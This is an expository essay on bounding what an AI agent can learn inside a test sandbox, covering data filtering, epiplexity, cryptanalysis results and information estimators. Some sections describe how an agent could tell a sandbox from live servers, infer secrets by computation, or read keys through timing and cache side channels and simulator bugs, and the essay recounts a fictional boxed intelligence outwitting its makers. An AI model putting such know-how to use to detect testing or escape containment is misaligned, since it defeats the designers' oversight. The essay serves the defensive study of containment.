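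Filtering whole documents can miss small pieces of information. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They calculated that, for the largest models, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing the filtered model had used to predict medical text equally well. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better in larger models.

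In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) train a model on filtered data while also training it to predict medical text badly. At a billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical articles to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. Some developers already filter their data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out many viral sequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities but lists costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality among its difficulties.

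All these results measure how much effort it takes to acquire knowledge, and none of them gives a bound in bits. Even with a factor of 7,000, the filtered data could still contain the fact in a form that a better learner could use. The factor is also an average over a whole field, and an agent that is bad at medicine in general can still know the one dose that matters. Filtering can make it more plausible that an agent did not know something, but a certificate would have to treat the agent's ignorance as an assumption.

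### How much can follow from very little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, described an extreme case of inference in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. A civilisation of exceptionally intelligent people notices a message in the changing brightness of the stars. The message arrives so slowly that they can study each part for years. They work out a great deal about the senders' world from it, realise that they live in a simulation, and eventually outwit its makers. The people stand for an AI in a box that thinks much faster than its designers.

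Information theory gives a reason to take this seriously. An uncompressed image with a million pixels takes up 24 million bits, while the basic laws of a world might fit into a few thousand. A single image could therefore, in principle, contain enough bits for an observer that considers simple theories first to pick out the right one.

But the size of an image is only an upper limit on how much evidence it contains. An observation favours one theory over another only if the two theories give it different probabilities. If its probability is p under the first theory and q under the second, it provides log₂(p/q) bits of evidence for the first. When p and q are equal, it provides none, however large the image or intelligent the observer.

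Suppose the live servers run one of two versions of a library, the sandbox imitates that version, and the agent wants to know which one it is. The only visible difference is that one version fails on 0.10% of requests and the other on 0.11%. If the true rate is 0.10%, each request gives the agent about 0.000007 bits of evidence on average, so it would need about 1.5 million requests to collect 10 bits, which corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1. If a configuration file also gave the version number, the agent would need to read only one line. If both versions behaved identically in the sandbox, no amount of data would help the agent tell them apart.

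Yudkowsky's story is a good warning against assuming that a small leak is harmless, but it does not show that any small amount of data is enough to infer a given fact. The data must depend on that fact, and the observer must know enough to recognise how. A mind that knew nothing about our world would probably learn very little from one screenshot of an office calendar. A language model has read much of what people have written, so it could infer the country from a public holiday and the date format, and perhaps the company from the names of its meeting rooms. Designers judging what a screenshot gives away should therefore assume that the reader has at least that much background knowledge.

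## Knowledge gained by computation

Suppose the agent reads the source code of the compression library on Monday, reads nothing new after that, and finds the memory flaw on Thursday just by thinking. By Shannon's measure, the agent gained all its information about the flaw on Monday, although it could not have attacked anything before Thursday.

This follows from the definition of entropy. Let V be the list of all archives that trigger the flaw. If the agent knows which compiler and processor the company uses, the code determines V completely, so

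Ent(V | code) = 0.

An agent that has the code has no uncertainty about V left to reduce, even if it cannot program at all.

The conditional bound I(V;H|K) ≤ b is useless here because b is the same whether or not the agent finds the flaw. A public library was probably in the agent's training data, in which case K already includes the code and the designers can prove the bound with b = 0. That proof is correct even if the agent goes on to write a working exploit. If the library is private and K does not include it, b has to cover all the agent's initial uncertainty about V as soon as the agent can read the file.

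### Learning chess from the rules

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, as an example of knowledge gained by computation. It used no human games, only the rules, which fit on a page, and its learning algorithm is also simple to describe. After thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, it played at a superhuman level, and its network held megabytes of information.

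Classical measures of information capture almost none of what AlphaZero learned about chess. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed will print the entire network if it runs for long enough, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is small. Its Shannon entropy comes only from the seed, which has nothing to do with chess. A designer who put AlphaZero in a sandbox with only a chessboard could have proved that the sandbox contained no information about tactics beyond the rules, yet AlphaZero would still have learned to beat any human player.

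### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption in both theories, that the observer has unlimited computing power. They introduce a time limit, T, and define two quantities for a random set of data, X:

1. Consider every program that, within T steps, can both generate data like X and calculate the probability of any particular outcome.
2. For each program P, add its length in bits to the average number of bits it takes to record the data using P's probabilities.
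3. Pick the program with the smallest total, P*. Its length is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the average number of bits for the data is the time-bounded entropy.

In symbols, P* minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], where E stands for the average over X, and

Epi(X) = |P*|, Ent_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Take the server log that never contains two 0s in a row. A program that treats it as coin tosses might be 100 bits long and need 1 bit per symbol. A program that includes the rule about 0s might be 300 bits long and need 0.667 bits per symbol. The longer program gives the smaller total once the log has about 600 symbols, which takes ten hours at one symbol a minute. If no other program does better, a week's log has an epiplexity of 300 bits and a time-bounded entropy of about 6,720 bits.

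The excess entropy of the same log is only 0.252 bits, because it is defined for an observer that already has the right model. Epiplexity counts the model itself, so it includes what a new agent has to discover. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a log that repeats a short pattern has little of either.

### What a time limit can hide

The time limit matters most for encrypted and pseudorandom data. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from random bits. If the sandbox stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits and displays them, their Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, since the seed determines all of them.

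Finzi and colleagues prove that an efficient observer is in a very different position. (Here "efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data.) For a generator that stretches its seed to n bits,

Ent_T ≥ n − 2 − nε and Epi ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant and ε is the generator's imperfection, the largest advantage that any efficient test has in telling its output from coin tosses. If ε is tiny, the million bits are almost pure noise to this observer and contain almost no structure it could learn.

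The proof turns any good predictor into a test:

1. To record a string in t fewer bits than its length n, a program P must give it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t).
2. Probabilities add up to 1, so P can do this for at most 2^(n−t) strings, which is a share of 2^−t of all strings of that length. A truly random string therefore saves t bits with a probability of at most 2^−t.
3. Checking whether P saves t bits is itself an efficient test. The generator's output can therefore save t bits with a probability of at most 2^−t + ε.
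4. Adding these probabilities for t from 1 to n shows that the average saving is at most 1 + nε bits, so the time-bounded entropy is close to n.
5. The program for coin tosses already achieves a total of n bits plus a constant. The best program cannot have a larger total, which leaves almost nothing for the epiplexity.

If the agent's computing time is limited, reading a public key no longer counts as learning the private key, provided the encryption is as hard to break as people believe. Such a limit can therefore support a much tighter bound than Shannon's for a sandbox that contains encrypted files.

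### Estimating epiplexity from a training curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They train a network on the data and record its loss in bits at each new token. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level:

epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss at step i − final loss).

If the loss is 5 bits per token for the first 100,000 tokens and 3 bits after that, the estimate is 200,000 bits. The loss never falls on coin tosses and falls almost at once on a repeating log, so the estimate is small in both cases. Excess entropy is a similar sum that uses the uncertainties h(L) instead of the losses and assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues repeat the training with networks of different sizes and keep the one that gives the smallest total within the computing budget.

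They acknowledge that the area is not a rigorous estimate. It is the difference between two code lengths, each of which may be longer than necessary, so the errors may not cancel. A program of the estimated length is also not guaranteed to run within the time limit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since supported the method with a theorem that a quantity of this kind is an upper bound on one description length for the trained parameters. However, that length is relative to the parameters the training algorithm tends to produce, so the theorem does not limit what other programs could extract.

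*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rigorous alternative. A "student" network generates candidate texts, and a "teacher" network trained on real data selects which ones the student trains on. Anyone with the same starting network and a record of the selections can rebuild the student exactly, so the record is a valid code for it. The record is short when student and teacher nearly agree. In Finzi and colleagues' comparison, the area under the curve was typically several times larger than this code. But the code is also biased, because it never shrinks and so still includes what the student has since forgotten.

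The results of both methods describe the networks that the researchers trained. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture, the limited number of model sizes and imperfect training settings among the sources of error. They expect the ranking of datasets to stay the same despite these errors when the differences are large, which is enough for their purpose of choosing training data. They find that web text contains more epiplexity than chess games, and chess games more than small images, in which over 99% of the information is random. A certificate needs an upper limit that holds for every possible agent, which a ranking does not provide.

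### Three cellular automata

A cellular automaton shows how much the observer matters. It is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells. They trained transformers to predict the last row from the first and estimated both quantities for a dataset of 100 million tokens.

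| Rule | What each cell does at every step | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | Low | Low |
| 30 | Takes its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | Close to the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Reverses its own value if at least one neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

The first row determines the last under all three rules, so the Shannon uncertainty is zero. Under rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel out and the row moves 48 places to the right, which the networks learned quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and the networks kept improving with longer training.

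The result for rule 30 applies to networks that had to predict the last row directly, without writing out the rows in between, and not to agents in general. Working out the last row takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which a laptop can do in about a millisecond. A coding agent could write a short program, find the rule by trying all 256 on a few examples, and then predict every row perfectly. For that agent, the time-bounded entropy would be close to zero.

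Finzi and colleagues saw a similar change in another experiment with rule 54, where they let some networks write out the intermediate rows. With small compute budgets, these networks did worse than the ones that predicted the last row directly. Above a certain budget, they suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because a short program for simulating the rule had replaced many shortcuts about moving patterns.

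A short chess program that follows every line of play to the end would play perfectly, but it would need an enormous amount of computing, so AlphaZero relies on megabytes of shortcuts. Low epiplexity can therefore mean either that there is nothing to learn or that the agent has enough computing power to work everything out from a simple rule, so a designer who takes it as a sign of ignorance could be badly wrong.

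### Working backwards from what the sandbox shows

Finzi and colleagues also hid the first h cells of the starting row from the network, with h between 0 and 5, and trained it to predict the final row cell by cell. They used rows of 32 cells and ran rule 30 for only 4 steps. The hidden cells can have 2^h different values, so the lowest possible loss is h bits for the whole row.

The networks reached this loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, h. This fits a strategy of running the rule on all 2^h candidates and discarding those that contradict the cells seen so far. There are 32 candidates for 5 hidden bits and about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128, the length of a typical encryption key. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h.

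The program that produced the data picks a row, applies the rule and deletes a few cells. It does no such search, but the network has to learn to work backwards. Finzi and colleagues compare this to AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's remark about murder mysteries. A reader who can predict the murderer's name must have worked it out from the clues, but the author may have picked the murderer first and added the clues afterwards.

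In an easier experiment, networks received sequences generated from eight symbols, along with only some of the probabilities used to generate each sequence. They learned to use the probabilities they were given and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when the networks needed both skills than when they had all the probabilities or none.

These experiments bear on the bound because the bound depends on the length of the environment's program. A 16,000-bit program can give the agent at most 16,000 bits about outside facts, but Finzi and colleagues suspect that epiplexity has no comparable limit. If they are right, the best predictive program could be arbitrarily longer than the program that generates the data.

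The exception is when the sandbox's program G can also calculate, within the time limit, the probability of everything it shows. G is then a candidate for P*, with a total of |G| + Ent(X). No program can record the data in fewer than Ent(X) bits on average, so P* cannot be longer than G. But if what the sandbox shows depends on many hidden choices, G may be unable to calculate those probabilities quickly, for the same reason that the hidden bits were difficult for the network.

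### Can epiplexity repair the bound?

Epiplexity does capture the kind of learning that Shannon's measures miss, but if the designers tried to prove a limit on it instead, they would run into difficulties with the arithmetic, the size of an exploit and the time limit.

The earlier bounds relied on the chain rule, which gives the same total for a history whatever the order of its parts. For an observer with limited computing time, the order can change the total. An agent that sees two large primes in the sandbox can predict their product, but an agent that sees the product first may be unable to work out the primes, so they look random when they appear. A one-way permutation is a one-to-one scrambling of strings that is easy to compute but infeasible to undo. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any such permutation, the totals for the two orders of input and output differ by more than any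 fixed multiple of log n, where n is the length of the strings.

The order of the data can also affect how much structure an agent learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves first or the final position first. The networks that saw the position first found the games harder to predict, but they acquired more epiplexity. After further training, they were much better at judging which side was ahead. Designers who measure the epiplexity of files in one order could therefore underestimate what an agent would learn from the same files in another order.

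An exploit is also very small compared with everything else an agent learns. Suppose the shortest archive that triggers the library's flaw is 400 bits long. This archive is 400 bits of noise, with almost no epiplexity, to an observer that has the code but too little time to find the flaw. An observer with enough time can find the archive with a short search program, so the 400 bits of time-bounded entropy disappear. The epiplexity is then just the length of the search program, so it hardly changes when the observer becomes able to exploit the flaw.

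*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) argues that a learner seeing only a simulated market's output has a lot of structure to discover, but once it has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the output given that code can collapse. The same applies to a library whose source code is available in the sandbox. The agent can run the code to predict what it will do, so its behavior may have little epiplexity given the code, even if the library has a flaw that nobody has found.

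Practical estimates are far too coarse to detect 400 bits. Qiu and colleagues' code uses roughly one bit per parameter for language models that balance model size and training data efficiently, or about a billion bits for a billion-parameter model. Even with a perfect estimate, the designers would not know what the bits were about. Finzi and colleagues emphasise that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, distinguish it from the mutual information between an agent's internal state and a chosen property of its environment. Only the mutual information is about a particular fact, but it does not count what an agent learns by deduction, which is the problem the designers were trying to fix.

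The designers would also have to choose the computing limit T. Takahashi and Hayashi note that a learner with a larger budget can encode more about its environment. Finzi and colleagues calculate that, with scaling exponents typical of language models, epiplexity grows roughly as T^0.19 while computing is scarce, so an agent with ten times as much computing would extract about 55% more. T has to cover all the computing that anyone might apply to the history for as long as the flaw remains dangerous, not just the computing available during the test. An agent that remembers the library's code can keep working on it after deployment, and the developers may give the transcript to a stronger model next year.

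A more promising approach is to limit the agent's chance of success at one task. The designers could try to prove that no agent computing for at most T steps can guess the password with a probability above one in a million. Cryptographers define security in a similar way, and usually prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve some mathematical problem. Such a proof may be available if the sandbox contains the password only in encrypted form. The designers then have to assume that the mathematical problem is hard, just as Finzi and colleagues' theorem on pseudorandom generators assumes that secure generators exist. The flaw in the compression library has no corresponding problem that they could assume is hard, because nobody designed the library so that finding its flaws would be as hard as breaking a cipher.

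### Hard problems that became easier in 2026

Cryptography is a good test of such assumptions, since experts spend years trying to break a scheme before anyone relies on it. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

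For the smallest version of HAWK, the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The HAWK team then withdrew the scheme from consideration, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026). The practical damage was small because nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack still takes exponential time and remains impractical against the larger keys.

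The model found the attack through several agents working together in a sandbox with mathematical software and published papers on cryptography. The researcher supervising them did not specialize in this type of cryptography and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas. HAWK's public specification already determined the weakness, so the discovery added zero bits of information by Shannon's measure. A certificate that the sandbox contained no secret information about HAWK would have been correct, but the agents would still have found the attack.

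Anthropic also used the model to study a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. In the first runs, the model found nothing and wrote that improving on the known attacks was impossible. A researcher then sent it a few short messages that urged it to look for new ideas but contained no facts about the cipher. Within about a week, the model had an attack on the weakened version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical. The full cipher is unaffected. If the designers had stopped after the first runs, they might have concluded that the model could not find such an attack.

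Checking the AES result took two researchers nearly a month. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running it against a weaker version of the scheme, but that subtle speed-ups are much harder to check. An auditor reading the transcripts of a sandbox test faces the same difficulty and could easily mistake a real discovery for a failed idea.

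Models have had similar success against schemes other than HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) reports results from CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that researchers released in July. Five models each broke 65% to 86% of the schemes in the easier group and six to twelve of the full-strength schemes.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

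According to the joint statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A certificate that relied on one of these algorithms may therefore have been wrong when the designers issued it, even if the sandbox matched its specification. Since the companies have not named the algorithms, most designers cannot yet tell which of their assumptions have failed.

Designers who rely on encryption can allow for such discoveries by using longer keys. If an attacker can try ten trillion keys per second and a new method halves the effective length of every key, trying all the possibilities would take about three weeks for a 128-bit key but still about 10¹⁸ years for a 256-bit key. A longer key gives no protection against a method that makes the underlying problem easy, so it is safer to leave the password out of the sandbox. The compression library has to stay, and the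 designers have no good way to estimate how much computing it would take to find its flaw.

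## Computing the bounds for a real test environment

The logs and card decks above are small enough to solve exactly. A company's sandbox has a file server, a mail server and simulated colleagues, and nobody can write down its whole interface. Its designers can instead estimate the quantities from recorded tests, calculate them from a simplified model, or use cruder limits that follow from how they built the sandbox.

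### Estimates that come out too low

Suppose the designers have a recording of the Even process, the log of a server whose jobs take exactly two minutes, and want to estimate its excess entropy. They can only count blocks of some finite length L. If they somehow knew the true entropy rate h, their estimate would be H(L) − hL. From single symbols, this gives 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.252 bits, although the true value is 0.918. In practice they have to estimate h from the same blocks, using h(L), which is too high and lowers the result further:

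| Block length L | Estimate of E with the true h (bits) | Estimate of E with h(L) (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.252 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.459 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.689 | 0.274 |
| 8 | 0.861 | 0.653 |
| 16 | 0.915 | 0.889 |

Crutchfield and Feldman prove that finite-length estimates of this kind never exceed E. For a certificate, this is the dangerous direction.

Another of their examples hides its structure completely at first. The log shows two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the two were equal and 1 if they differed, and then starts again. Every pair of neighbouring symbols is exactly as common as it would be for coin tosses, so an auditor who counts only pairs finds no structure at all. The excess entropy is 2.25 bits: log₂ 3 for the position in the cycle, plus one bit that the past and future share at two positions out of three. (Crutchfield and Feldman give 2 bits, which is slightly too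 low.)

Longer blocks reduce the error but require much more data. In *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) calculate how much of the Even process's excess entropy the mutual information between a past block and a future block captures. To capture 90% of it, the designers need about nine symbols on each side. (The paper gives eight, but eight symbols capture only 88%.) The process can produce 10,945 different sequences of 18 symbols, and a week's log has only 10,080 entries, so the designers would have less than one observation per sequence on average. Marzen and Crutchfield mention an earlier analysis that used three past symbols and two future ones and captured only 0.29 of the 0.918 bits.

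Having too few samples can also push the estimate up, and the designers can't count on the two errors to cancel. Suppose they cut a log of coin tosses into 1,000 pairs of neighbouring 50-symbol blocks. The blocks will almost certainly all be different, so each past block is followed by a unique future block. If the designers treat the recorded frequencies as probabilities, they get a mutual information of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, when the true value is zero. According to *Information-theoretic analysis of temporal dependence in discrete stochastic processes* (2025), all entropy estimators get worse when samples are scarce, so every dataset has a maximum block length that one can trust.

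The bounds are much harder to compute for ordinary text than for the Even process, where the overestimate h(L) − h halves with every two extra symbols. Crutchfield and Feldman cite studies of books such as *Moby Dick* in which the overestimate shrinks roughly as a power of L, with an exponent between 0.4 and 0.6. If the exponent is 0.5, halving the overestimate takes blocks four times as long. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes measurements with much longer contexts, in which the uncertainty about the next piece of text was often still falling at around 10,000 characters. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) puts the noise in such measurements at about 0.02 bits per character. When L is 10,000, an error of 0.02 in h changes H(L) − hL by 200 bits, which is more than a 128-bit key contains.

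### What samples can and cannot prove

The designers could instead estimate the quantity they care about, the mutual information between a secret and the history. They could run the test many times, with a different made-up key in the company's systems each time, and check whether what the agent sees depends on the key.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that test runs can establish only a limited amount of leakage. The result covers any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the source of the data. That bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is 47 bits for a million test runs. Such a method would need about 10¹⁸ runs to prove that a sandbox leaks an entire 128-bit key.

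The proof constructs a source that looks the same but has little entropy:

1. Take any source and look at its rarest outcomes, those that N samples will almost never contain twice.
2. Replace them with a limited set of equally likely outcomes, a fixed multiple of N² of them. N samples will almost never contain any of these twice either.
3. The method sees the same pattern of repeats from both sources, so it cannot tell them apart.
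4. The altered source has so few possible outcomes that its entropy, and therefore any mutual information with it, is at most about 2 ln N + 5. The method must be right about this source too, so it cannot return a higher number for the original.

According to *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), similar limits hold for a wider family of measures of dependence.

A certificate needs an upper bound, and samples are even less helpful for finding one. Suppose the sandbox displays a 128-bit string in every run, which is random in one version and in another is the key, scrambled by a fixed rule that the designers don't know about. The mutual information with the key is 0 bits in the first version and 128 in the second. But a million runs will almost certainly never use the same key twice, so both versions produce a million unrelated-looking pairs of keys and strings. A method that is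 reliable for every possible scrambling rule therefore has to give an upper bound of 128 bits in both cases, which the designers already knew from the length of the key.

Proving an upper bound on what the history reveals means proving that no reader, however clever, could predict the key beyond a certain accuracy. McAllester and Stratos similarly compare lower bounds on entropy to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence", and they are not surprised that such proofs are infeasible.

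Estimates without guarantees can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information by training one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second loss from the first. In an artificial test where the true value was 153 bits, this method gave 150 and MINE, a popular neural estimator, gave 50. Their method gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for randomly shuffled pairs. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second result gives an idea of the size of the error. The estimate can be too high or too low, because either loss can be too high.

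Newer estimators work well when the dependence is simple. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, tested several on pairs of 500-dimensional data points. When the dependence came from 10 underlying variables and the true value was 4 bits, a few hundred samples were enough. At 8 bits, the common estimator InfoNCE levelled off near 7, its maximum with batches of 128 samples. Another, SMILE, gave values that were far too high as the amount of data grew, although a modified version stayed accurate. When the 4 bits were spread across 500 underlying variables, 100,000 samples were not enough for a reliable estimate.

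A leak spread thinly over thousands of files would resemble this last case. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller parts of the data and reporting failure if the results do not follow a straight line. They write that no accepted test for such failures existed before. The check is useful, but a stable estimate is evidence only about the patterns the network was able to find.

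### When the designers know the model

Because the designers wrote the sandbox, they might calculate everything from its program instead of using samples. Even then, statistical complexity may be infinite. In *Divergent Predictive States*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) study hidden Markov chains, in which a hidden state changes at random and the observer sees only the symbols it produces. Their example has two hidden states and two symbols. An exact predictor has to track the probability of each hidden state, and the probabilities it can reach form a Cantor set, such as the set of points left after removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Jurgens and Crutchfield write that such chains typically have infinitely many predictive states.

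Since C is infinite here, they measure how fast it grows as the predictor records its probabilities more precisely. For this Cantor set, each additional binary digit of precision adds at most 0.63 bits of memory, so 20 digits add at most about 13 bits.

The past of a hidden Markov chain can affect its future only through the hidden state, so the excess entropy E, the information the past gives about the future, cannot exceed the entropy of that state. With two hidden states, E is at most 1 bit, even when the statistical complexity C is infinite. The same argument applies to a sandbox, but its hidden state is the entire contents of its memory and disks, so the bound could be billions of bits.

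Excess entropy and statistical complexity also assume that the environment is stationary, and a queue of bug reports that empties over the week isn't. Crutchfield and Feldman point out that drift makes long blocks unreliable, since the probabilities change while the observer is still collecting data. Unlike people who study natural processes, sandbox designers can reset the sandbox and run the same week a thousand times, so they can estimate Friday's probabilities from a thousand Fridays. The mutual information between a secret and the history doesn't require stationarity. But a low excess entropy measured from Monday to Wednesday doesn't limit what an agent could learn from a file that appears on Friday.

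Kolmogorov complexity raises a different problem, because no program can calculate it in general. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of more than a million bits. That program would be a short description of the string, which is a contradiction. However, the designers can find an upper bound without knowing the exact value. If the sandbox's files compress from 20 gigabytes to 6, their complexity is at most 6 gigabytes plus the length of the decompression program. The designers cannot find out in general whether a much shorter description exists.

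### What an approximate model costs

If the exact model is too large to work with, the designers could simplify it. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon developed for lossy compression, describes how much accuracy one loses by keeping fewer bits. Marzen and Crutchfield apply it to prediction. The rate is how much information a predictor keeps about the past, and the distortion is the predictive information it loses. A predictor that keeps the exact causal state has a rate of C and no distortion, while one that keeps nothing has a rate of zero and a distortion of E.

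The direct way to calculate the curve between these extremes uses a table with a row for every past block and a column for every future block. For a binary log, Marzen and Crutchfield put the practical limit at blocks of about 16 symbols. They prove that a smaller set of inputs, the log's causal states, gives the same curve. The rows of this table are the states of the log read forwards, and the columns are the states of the log read backwards. For the Even process, the table is two by two. Future symbols identify the present state exactly, so a predictor loses one bit of predictive information for every bit of memory it saves. A predictor that keeps 0.5 of the 0.918 bits loses the other 0.418.

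This makes the calculation much easier, but only for designers who already have the causal states. When there are infinitely many, a finite model can come arbitrarily close, but Marzen and Crutchfield leave open how errors in the model affect the curve. This is a serious gap for a certificate, because if a simplified model retains 10 bits of predictive information, the safe limit is 10 bits plus the distortion, and the designers need an upper bound on that distortion too.

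A model with low distortion can also miss a leak of the secret. Dropping a key that appears only once causes no distortion, because the key does not help predict the future. The theory allows the designers to preserve information about the secret instead, but they would then need to know how the secret and the history depend on each other, which is what they were trying to find out. And because distortion is an average, a model that ignores a rare but complete leak can still have very low distortion.

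### Limits that hold by construction

One upper bound that requires no estimation is the combined length of the sandbox's program (including its files) and its random seeds, if nothing else reaches the sandbox during the test. With a 256-bit seed, this bound is 16,256 bits for the two-kilobyte program described earlier and about 32 billion bits for a sandbox with four gigabytes of files.

For large sandboxes, the capacity of the observation channel usually gives a lower limit. Suppose the agent reads 100,000 tokens during the test, from a vocabulary of 131,072. Since 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each token can carry at most 17 bits, so the total is

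100,000 × 17 = 1,700,000 bits.

This holds for every agent, whether or not the environment is stationary and however many causal states it has. The designers only have to count everything that reaches the agent. For example, if the agent can also distinguish 1,000 different delays in the reply to each of 2,000 commands, that adds about 20,000 bits.

But 1.7 million bits is enough for 13,000 128-bit keys, or 4,250 copies of a 400-bit archive that triggers a flaw in the compression library. An agent that works for a week could easily read a thousand times as many tokens.

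Real text is far more predictable than this limit assumes, and samples can help bound its entropy. A language model can predict each observation from everything that came before it, including the agent's actions. The model's code length is the number of bits needed to record the observations using its predictions. The average code length is an upper bound on the observations' entropy, and therefore on what an agent with no prior knowledge of the secret learns about it. McAllester and Stratos show that samples can estimate this average reliably if the code length has a maximum.

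Suppose the model needs an average of 300,000 bits per transcript over 1,000 independent runs, and never more than 1.7 million. The designers can then be 99% confident that the true average is below about 390,000 bits. To shrink the margin of error from about 90,000 bits to 1,000, they would need nearly eight million runs.

This lower figure applies only to the agent that produced the transcripts, while the limit of 1.7 million covers every agent. Another agent might tell the sandbox to print files of random characters, and its observations could then carry far more bits per token.

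The designers can narrow the channel instead. If the agent submits 200 bug fixes and sees only "pass" or "fail" for each, it can learn at most 200 bits, which is still more than the 128 bits in a 128-bit key. A single yes-or-no answer can carry 1 bit, which is 50 times the 0.02 bits the designers could allow in the earlier example with 1,024 possible passwords. Channel capacity is much more useful for large secrets. If the company has a gigabyte of random, incompressible data, an agent that reads 100,000 tokens can learn at most about 0.02% of it.

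## When the real sandbox differs from its specification

Counting the bits that reach the agent gives a safe limit only if the designers count all of them. They usually work from a specification, which lists the commands the agent can give and the replies it can receive. Every bound so far applies to this declared interface. The actual interface gives the probability of each observation the agent can make in the running sandbox, for every action it can take there.

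Let H be the history that the declared interface covers, and H′ whatever else the agent observes. The chain rule gives

I(W;H,H′) = I(W;H) + I(W;H′|H).

A certificate limits only the first term. The designers may correctly prove that this term is zero while the second term is 128 bits, the full length of a key. The actual interface can also have the same possible replies as the declared one but give them with different probabilities, for example if a supposedly random file name depends on the key.

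### Delays, shared hardware and bugs

A specification normally fixes what the sandbox replies, but not how long it takes to reply. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) describes how delays can leak information between programs that share a processor. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If a live server has just filled the cache with its own data, the agent's next read is slower. The agent can therefore learn something about the server by timing its own programs, even if the two never exchange a message.

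Even a very noisy delay matters, because the agent can measure it often. If the busy signal from the shared disk were wrong 49% of the time instead of 11%, its capacity would be only about 0.0003 bits per reading. At a thousand readings a second, that would still total about 174,000 bits in a week, enough for more than 1,300 keys of 128 bits. The channel carries that much only if something on the server's side encodes the keys to suit the channel's noise. Buckley and colleagues assume this worst case, in which a hidden program deliberately sends the secrets, because nobody can rule out such programs in complex software.

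Bugs in the simulator also enlarge the interface. Suppose the specification forbids the agent to read other users' files, but the simulated file server skips this check for some unusual file names. An ε-transducer built from the specification assigns the forbidden reply zero probability, so it cannot be used to bound the agent's chance of discovering the bug or what the agent reads afterwards. If the designers calculated the interface from the sandbox's program instead, the result would include the bug but still omit the effects of the cache.

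If the live servers run the same file-server software, the bug is also an outside fact, like the flaw in the compression library.

### Circuits and players that used what nobody had declared

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one using 100 of the chip's cells. The algorithm tested 50 designs at a time on the real chip, then combined and randomly altered the best ones. An engineer would normally use a clock for this task, but Thompson gave the circuit none, and each cell reacts about 100,000 times faster than the signals change. After about 5,000 rounds, the circuit could tell the signals apart.

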